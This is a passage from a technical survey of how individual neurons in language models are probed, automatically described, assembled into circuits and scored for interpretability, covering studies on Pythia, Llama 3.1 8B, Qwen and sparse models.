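Researchers can also start with a concept and search for neurons that track it, rather than start with a neuron and ask what it means. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) did this for over 100 concepts, including parts of speech, programming languages and facts about people, in seven models from the Pythia family. These models share a design and training text but range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

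They use a *k-sparse probe*, a simple classifier that predicts whether a token or passage has a concept from the activity of at most k neurons in one layer. One neuron is enough to detect the concept if a probe with k = 1 succeeds, but the information is spread over several neurons if only probes with a larger k succeed.

A layer with 16,384 neurons contains over 700 billion sets of three, so trying them all is impractical. Gurnee and colleagues first kept the neurons whose average activity differed most between inputs with and without the concept. To find larger sets, they trained a probe on these neurons, dropped those with the smallest weights and repeated. To find small sets, they used an algorithm that provably finds the best set among the neurons kept in the first step. They then measured F1 on new text.

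For compound words such as "social security", many neurons in early layers separated the phrase almost perfectly from phrases containing only one of its words. On a wider range of text, the same neurons also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. The summed activity of three such neurons still picked out "social security" almost perfectly, because the three had few other phrases in common. Superposition predicts this pattern.

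Neurons that respond to the overall context fared better. One in a Pythia model with a billion parameters was active on the word "return" only in code written in Go, although many programming languages use that word. Others responded to French text. Fixing a French neuron at zero raised the prediction error on French by 8% in the smallest model and by only 0.2% in the largest, and hardly affected the error on other text. The effect was 40 times smaller in the largest model, which has about 43 times as many neurons as the smallest. That close match may be a coincidence, but it would be unsurprising if a typical neuron had less effect in a model with more neurons.

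On average, larger models needed fewer neurons per concept, but the concepts differed:

- Programming languages and facts about people became easier to detect with few neurons as the models grew.
- Parts of speech and compound words hardly changed.
- For some of the simplest properties of text, the smallest models needed the fewest neurons.

Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations, which have opposite effects on how many neurons a probe needs. Larger models have the capacity to represent rarer features, so new neurons appear for them. Larger models can also split a broad concept into narrower ones. A small model may have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, shouting and constants in computer code. A probe for "capital letters" then needs several neurons, although each is more precise.

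The average trend may also reflect the number of neurons searched. Gurnee and colleagues report the best layer of each model, and the largest model has far more layers and neurons to choose from. Its best match for "French" could therefore be better even if its typical neuron were no easier to label. Network Dissection's counts gave ResNet-152 the same advantage over narrower networks.

A neuron can score well on a probe for one concept even when most of its activity comes from other text. One neuron had an F1 above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, but titles made up less than half of its activity. Most of the rest came from section headings, so "title or heading" would be a better label. The score stayed high because headings were too rare among the random negative examples to affect it.

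The study also describes a neuron whose label depends on whether one looks at its input or output. OpenAI had pointed out that a neuron active on full stops might be signalling that the next word starts with a capital letter. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in Pythia that were always active on punctuation at the end of a sentence and raised the probability of most capitalised words. The label "full stops" would get a good simulation score even though it leaves out the effect on capitalised words.

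### Every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at the research organisation Transluce applied the method of Bills and colleagues to a newer and larger model. They described all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model with eight billion parameters, for about $21,000.

Llama's neurons multiply two numbers, only one of which passes through a nonlinear function, so their activity can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Each neuron therefore gets two descriptions, one for each. One neuron had its highest activity on phrases such as "east coast" and "eastern Sierra", and its lowest on places in the Pacific Northwest. A score based only on high activity would miss the Pacific Northwest pattern.

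The main improvement was to write many descriptions and keep the best. A version of GPT-4o-mini, trained on earlier successful descriptions, wrote 25 descriptions of each neuron's positive activations and 25 of its negative ones. A version of Llama trained as a simulator then scored them on 20 excerpts with extreme activity and five random ones. Descriptions of the same neuron can score very differently. Five descriptions of one neuron scored between 0.01 and 0.86, and the best listed word fragments containing "ab", such as "stab" and "CAB".

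On 100 random neurons, the machine-written descriptions scored an average of 0.61 on new excerpts, and a human expert's scored 0.55. The expert was one of the researchers and tried about three descriptions per neuron, compared with 25 for the machine. The simulator had also been trained on machine-written descriptions, so Choi and colleagues repeated the comparison using a larger Llama model without that training. The averages fell to 0.38 for the machine and 0.34 for the expert.

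The drop in score is more informative than the comparison with the expert. The same neurons and descriptions scored more than a third lower because a different model made the predictions. The GPT-2 XL average of 0.151 came from yet another simulator, with different text and a different explainer, so Llama's higher scores don't show that its neurons are easier to understand.

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator may have learned links between descriptions and activity that make no sense to people. They also found that the behaviour they wanted to understand sometimes depended on activity below the extreme range that the descriptions cover. Users of their tools found "Bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible, the same kind of error that Huang and colleagues had measured in GPT-2 XL.

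### Which findings still apply

All of these models are old by the standards of 2026, and some of the findings are out of date. In 2023, GPT-4's explanations were worse than people's, but a year later a small model with 25 attempts matched or beat an expert. The steady fall in scores from early to late layers also does not occur in every model. In Llama, the average score fell until layer 11 and then rose.

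It is still unclear how model size affects the scores. Bills and colleagues found that larger models scored much worse, while Choi and colleagues studied only one model and also changed the method. To settle the question, researchers would need to apply the same explainer and simulator to models of several sizes. Even then, Gurnee and colleagues' results suggest that the answer may depend on the kind of concept.

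The sampling problem still applies in full, because it follows from arithmetic and doesn't depend on how capable the model writing the descriptions is. Choi and colleagues conclude that practical uses need a score that penalises overly broad descriptions.

The advice to test on several collections of text also still applies. Chat models have made it more important, since they process conversations, code and ordinary prose. Choi and colleagues drew their excerpts from a million chat conversations and a large sample of web pages, but they didn't report whether a neuron gets the same description from each source.

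The causal result needs more caution because it comes from one small model and one generation of explanations. Newer evaluations increasingly test separately whether text that fits the description activates the neuron and whether raising the neuron's activity pushes the output in the direction described. Descriptions based on the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly can do well on the first test and badly on the second. A description based on the words that a neuron promotes, like those of Schwettmann and colleagues, takes only one matrix multiplication to produce.

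### What an untrained language model might score

The controls in these studies include random pairings, random directions and random groups of neurons. None of them shows how well a neuron in an untrained language model would score, and that score could be surprisingly high.

In a model with random weights, a first-layer neuron's activity depends mostly on the current token, and a few of some 50,000 tokens will happen to activate it most. For illustration, we can assume that its activity follows a bell curve across tokens, with negative values replaced by zero, and that these top tokens lie four standard deviations above the curve's centre. The ten scoring excerpts contain 640 tokens, and each of the five strongest excerpts contains one top token. A description that lists exactly those tokens, and so predicts high activity on them and none elsewhere, would get a correlation of about 0.48.

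That score is three times the average for GPT-2 XL, even though the neuron has learned nothing. It assumes that the explainer lists several unrelated tokens, and the description of word fragments containing "ab" shows that explainers can write lists. Neurons in deeper layers of an untrained model might score lower, because those layers mix in other tokens.

The description in this example would be correct and would deserve a high score, so a score of 0.5 can't by itself show that training gave the neuron a concept. To find out how much of Llama's average score comes from training, one could score an untrained copy using the same text, explainer and simulator, and compare the two models layer by layer.

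## Neurons in recent language models as parts of circuits

The low scores of GPT-2 XL's neurons helped persuade many researchers to switch from single neurons to learned features, especially those of sparse autoencoders. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, list the observations behind this switch. Neurons respond to many unrelated inputs, and automated descriptions of them often fit badly or change with the text. The way a model represents a concept also seems to change from layer to layer, and recalling a single fact seems to involve many neurons. Several studies from 2026 suggest that researchers gave up on neurons too early, partly because earlier comparisons had tested the wrong units.

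### Sparse autoencoder features and their problems

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) turns the activities x of one layer into a longer list of feature activities f:

f = g(W(x − b₁) + b₂)

Here W is a matrix of learned weights, b₁ and b₂ are learned constants, and g is usually the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The SAE then rebuilds x by multiplying each active feature's direction by that feature's activity and adding the results. It is trained to copy x accurately while using few active features. If neurons are hard to read because of superposition, the SAE should recover the features that share them. A *transcoder* is similar, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of copying one layer.

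A sparse autoencoder (SAE) never reproduces a model's activations exactly, and the error its features leave unexplained can affect the model's answer. When Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) built explanations from SAE features in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they allowed this error to count as one of the parts, although nobody can label it.

The features also depend on the size of the SAE. A small one might have a single feature for punctuation, while a larger one trained on the same layer has separate features for commas and full stops. Researchers call this *splitting*.

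A related problem is *absorption*. Suppose one feature responds to words that begin with "a" and another responds to "apple". The SAE can activate one fewer feature on "apple" by letting the apple feature represent both facts, which leaves the general feature inactive. The general feature's label then fits nearly everything that activates it, but wrongly predicts a response to "apple". The GPT-2 XL neuron that responded to "Wednesday" but not "Thursday" had the same kind of gap.

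The usual summary scores for SAE features, like those for neurons, often can't show whether a feature reflects anything the model learned. Text may already contain many sparse patterns, and a network with random weights could preserve them.

### Singular and plural verbs in Llama 3.1 8B

Arora and colleagues compared SAE features with neurons as parts of a *circuit*, a small set of units that accounts for a model's behaviour on a task. Their main task was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, the base version of the chat model whose neurons Choi and colleagues described. The model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents", and the reverse after "The parent". Harder sentences put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars have".

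Let m be the model's score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one, averaged over the test sentences. Arora and colleagues used two measures of a circuit C:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(not C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(M) is the result for the intact model. m(C) is the result when all units outside the circuit are fixed at their average activity, and m(not C) is the result when the units in the circuit are fixed instead. m(∅) is the result when all units are fixed.

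Suppose the intact model has a preference of 5, which falls to 1 when all the units are fixed. If the circuit alone gives a preference of 4.6, its faithfulness is 0.9. If removing the circuit leaves a preference of 1.2, its completeness is 0.05. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Despite the name, low completeness is good, because it means little of the behaviour remains without the circuit.

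For each type of sentence, the researchers ranked units by their estimated effect on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the highest-ranked ones on 40 new pairs. Circuits made of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of coordinates of the MLP's output. Earlier comparisons with SAE features made neurons look much worse than they are because they used those output coordinates, which lack a privileged basis. Some of the studies of vision transformers mix up the same two kinds of unit.

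SAE features still had a small advantage, which disappeared with a better way of estimating each unit's effect. The older method, integrated gradients, which Melander and colleagues also used, needed ten backward passes through the model, while the newer one, RelP, needs one. For a given sentence, RelP treats the attention weights and the other nonlinear factors as constants, which makes the model linear. A unit's effect is then the change in its activity between the two sentences of a pair, multiplied by the rate at which the preference changes with that activity. The final tests always used the original model.

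With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, matching SAE features. This is a tiny share of the model's MLP neurons, even though the same neuron at two word positions counts twice. Arora and colleagues report further support from Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

These 200 neurons don't perform the task alone, because the attention steps kept working and the other neurons still had their average activity. If those averages come from similar sentences, they may already signal to later layers that a verb is due, so that the circuit supplies only the difference between singular and plural. The connections are also much harder to interpret than the neurons. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of 0.8.

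### Controlling an answer without matching a concept

A circuit can be small even if its neurons don't each match one concept. Suppose a neuron responds to plural nouns, French text and dates. The agreement sentences contain no French or dates, so the neuron looks like a plural detector and is included in the circuit. But its activity on ordinary text would match "plural noun" poorly. Faithfulness measures what a group of neurons does for one task, while a concept score should also count what each neuron does elsewhere.

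The second task in the paper comes closer to testing labels. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model can first find the state, Texas, and then its capital, Austin. Arora and colleagues gave 50 such questions to the chat version of Llama. For the Dallas question, they found 257 neurons with large estimated effects and picked out 23 whose descriptions seemed particularly meaningful. Choi and colleagues had written those descriptions without this task in mind.

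The 23 neurons fell into six groups, labelled "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The researchers multiplied the activity of each group by a factor between −4 and 4. For every group except "state", this changed the model's top answer as the group's label suggests. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capitals of other states.

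Changing the activity of just one neuron in the "say a capital" group to between zero and twice its normal level was enough to switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions. The neuron is described as responding to the word "is" in references to state capitals. Huang and colleagues had found no single neuron in GPT-2 XL that could change an answer in their tasks, so their negative result doesn't hold for every model and task.

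This is good evidence for some labels, since the descriptions predicted the neurons' effects even though nobody had written them for this purpose. But the 23 neurons are only 9% of the 257, and the researchers chose them because their descriptions made sense. The paper gives no reason to think that the other 234 match concepts equally well. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret, and that the descriptions need to improve.

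Automated descriptions of neurons could be improved by covering what a neuron adds to the model's running total as well as what activates it. An active neuron adds a fixed list of numbers multiplied by its activity. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama that pushes the model towards "John" in two different settings, a text about a password cracker called John the Ripper and another about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automated description covers only what activates it and leaves out the name. A score based on activity would treat the two subjects as unrelated, though the neuron makes the same contribution in both cases.

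Shone and Dunlap report that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. This is a weaker claim than saying that each neuron has only one meaning, because a neuron could still contribute unrelated concepts at different times.

Their companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), tests whether such labels are useful. The researchers chose neurons by what activates them and what they contribute, then used those neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neuron labels are therefore useful for new text, but usually not the best option when enough labelled examples are available.

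### Neuron groups found without a chosen task

Researchers who choose a task in advance will find only the circuits they think to look for. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, instead searched for groups of neurons that work together on ten million pieces of text, mostly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical pages. They used the base version of Llama 3.1 8B:

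1. For each piece of text, estimate how much each neuron affects the model's top prediction for the next token, and keep the five most important neurons in each layer.
2. Link neurons that appear on these lists together more often than their individual frequencies would suggest.
3. Divide the resulting graph into groups, called *communities*, of at most 128 neurons.
4. Test each community on new text by removing it, and then by keeping it while removing almost all the other MLP neurons in the same layers.

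They measured the change in output probabilities with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the probabilities stay the same. A community passed on a given text if removing it gave a divergence of at least 0.7 and keeping only that community gave at most 0.2. Removing all the layers' neurons also had to give at least 0.7, because otherwise any small group would seem sufficient in layers that don't matter.

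One community makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Shilov and colleagues tested six of its neurons, spread over six layers, on 8,000 texts that ended in "an". Removing these six gave a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons changed most predictions very little. When Shilov and colleagues instead kept the six and four neurons that matter for many kinds of text, and removed the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, the median divergence was only 0.053.

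The label "after *an*" fits the full community well, since 99.7% of the 20,339 texts on which the community passed the tests ended in "an". But this figure measures where the community has a decisive effect, not where its individual neurons are active. One of the six neurons could respond strongly to something else in other texts and still help predict a vowel after "an".

The neurons can also replace one another. In a closer study of 100 texts, the strongest neuron alone prevented most of the divergence, which was 0.68 when only that neuron was left and 4.56 when all six were removed. Yet removing any one neuron from the full group left the divergence at 0.06 or 0.07. Other communities depend much more on one member. In a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

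Shilov and colleagues found thousands of communities, including groups for closing brackets, completing common phrases and multiplying numbers. At least one community passed the tests on 10.3% of new texts. For shuffled communities, the figure was 3%. According to the paper's appendix, that figure came from a separate run with a tenth as much text, so the two may not be strictly comparable.

The tests require a community to account for only one layer's contribution, so passing them explains only part of a prediction. The share of texts that passed was 8.7% when a single community had to account for at least four layers, and 3.3% when it had to account for at least twelve. The method may also miss many groups because it examines only the last token of each text and places each neuron in one group at a time, so these figures don't set an upper limit on how often small groups of neurons control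 a prediction.

A language model sorted the communities by type of behaviour. It labelled 42.3% as common phrases and 19.5% as suppressing or adjusting the probability of particular tokens. Shilov and colleagues warn that these labels may be wrong or too broad, citing errors that Huang and colleagues found in descriptions of GPT-2 XL's neurons.

Some important neurons may not have an everyday label. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in one layer that help Llama add numbers and count through months, weekdays and hours. These neurons follow repeating cycles of different lengths. A standard list of concepts would probably include "Tuesday" and "number", but not those cycles. Shilov and colleagues checked their own method against these findings, and its top 40 neurons for each task included 61% to 93% of the neurons already known for that task.

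### The same neurons under a more generous standard

Shilov and colleagues motivate their search partly with *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from October 2026 in which Cammarata argues that most neurons in modern networks are readable after all. Cammarata had helped write *Zoom In*, which made the cat-and-car neuron famous, and the 2023 study of GPT-2 XL. He treats a neuron's positive and negative activity as two separate *poles*. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

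Cammarata thinks many neurons that seem to respond to a mixture of unrelated inputs have spread to related patterns during training. One neuron first responded to "iy", then to "diy" and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". A list of its inputs would look arbitrary to anyone who hadn't seen the steps in between.

He now describes the cat-and-car neuron as a detector of pointed, V-shaped outlines. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes push its activity in the opposite direction. These extra cases support the new label, because "cats and cars" would not have predicted them. But a proper test would also count how many V-shaped objects leave the neuron inactive.

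By the most generous measure in the 2023 study, 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons were interpretable. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata, using newer AI tools, now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. The model's weights haven't changed since 2019, and sampling error is only about 4 points in either direction, so the rest of the jump must come from better tools, a different standard for interpretability, or both. thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, makes the same objection to comparing the old 1.7% with the new 90%.

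According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Cammarata himself says the percentages depend on how much weak activity one includes and what one counts as a single thing, and he advises against relying on them too heavily.

Architecture may also affect how many neurons are interpretable. Cammarata retrained the image network InceptionV1 with later improvements to its design, keeping its size and training data the same. He says the share of interpretable neurons in the last layer rose from almost zero to 99% or 100%. If independent raters agree, this would be strong evidence that a layer can have few interpretable neurons because of the network's design rather than a shortage of units.

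### Descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to that essay, tests descriptions more directly. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model with 35 billion parameters, over 20 times as many as GPT-2 XL. Each of the model's layers contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them.

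Tigges and colleagues traced what drives each neuron and what later parts of the model do with its output, then grouped these uses into *modes*. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. They also had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write short descriptions, which they tested in three ways:

- A judge model used the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy.
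- A simulator predicted the neuron's activity token by token. Where activity was high, putting these predictions in place of the real values recovered 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, relative to the most that could be recovered.
- A model wrote new text from the description that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The last result is hard to achieve with a badly wrong description, because the writer has to produce an input that strongly activates the neuron rather than recognise one. But the description may still be incomplete, since a writer who knows the main kind of input that activates a neuron can activate it strongly without knowing about a second kind.

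The 95% figure is less impressive for a neuron that is rarely active, because most of the passages the judge picks are then false alarms, as they were for human raters of rare concepts. If one passage in 1,000 activates the neuron and the judge is equally accurate on active and inactive passages, fewer than 2% of its picks will activate the neuron.

Random text is also an easy comparison. One neuron in the study responds to Colorado and, rarely, to "tornado". The description "American states" would be too broad, but a judge could still use it to separate passages about Colorado from random passages, which seldom mention any state. Oikarinen and colleagues showed that this kind of sampling often fails to penalise broad labels. Passages about Utah or Kansas would be a much better test.

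The 73% figure is stronger evidence because it depends on the model's behaviour and not only on a correlation between two sets of numbers. However, it applies to the extremes of activity. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their effect above the 97th percentile of activity or below the 3rd. If that is right, moderate activity matters less than tests of image networks suggested, and a label that fits only the extremes may be good enough for many purposes.

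They support this with an ablation test. For each token, they removed the weakest 92.2% of the activities in the experts the router had chosen. The model's *loss*, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%.

### More neurons per token in larger models

A test of one model can't show whether neurons get easier or harder to read as models grow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applies the same rule to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, it reports how many of the strongest neurons the model must keep on each token to limit the rise in its loss to 2.9%.

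| Model family | Parameters | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons needed on each token fell with model size in all four families, for example from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed on each token still rose steeply. Even if every neuron had a perfect label, a person would have to read far more labels in the larger model to cover every neuron that mattered for one token.

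The comparison may be a little unfair to large models. They usually start with a lower loss, so a 2.9% rise is a smaller absolute change for them. The numbers also measure sparsity, not whether a neuron matches a concept, so they don't contradict the descriptions that Tigges and colleagues tested.

inneratom-ai also found that the original 7.8% leaves out one expert in each layer that processes every token. When the count includes it, the same rule keeps about 18% of the neurons in use. Ranking all the neurons together brings this down to 12%, which is still a small share.

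The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. A neuron in an expert that receives mostly computer code may respond only to code, regardless of its weights. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The post doesn't include this check for the Qwen model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself. Neuron scores from mixture-of-experts models can't be compared with those from ordinary models until researchers run such a check.

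### Language models trained to be sparse

All of these studies look for interpretable parts in models that nobody designed to be interpretable. Arora and colleagues speculate that some recent design changes have accidentally made models easier to interpret, since mixture-of-experts models use only some of their neurons on each token. A more direct approach is to train models to be sparse.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained language models with most of their weights fixed at zero. Each neuron has only a few connections, so a person can trace where its input comes from and where its output goes. For several simple tasks, the researchers removed every part of the model that the task didn't need. Many of the remaining neurons matched natural concepts, and the few connections between them were easy to interpret.

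The size of these remaining circuits measures readability without relying on written labels. But a small circuit can still contain neurons that are hard to name, and the researchers' own interpretation of circuits for a few hand-made tasks is weaker evidence than a blind test on ordinary text.

At a given size, a model with sparser weights is easier to interpret but less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues found it difficult to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Llama 3.1 8B has over a hundred times as many.
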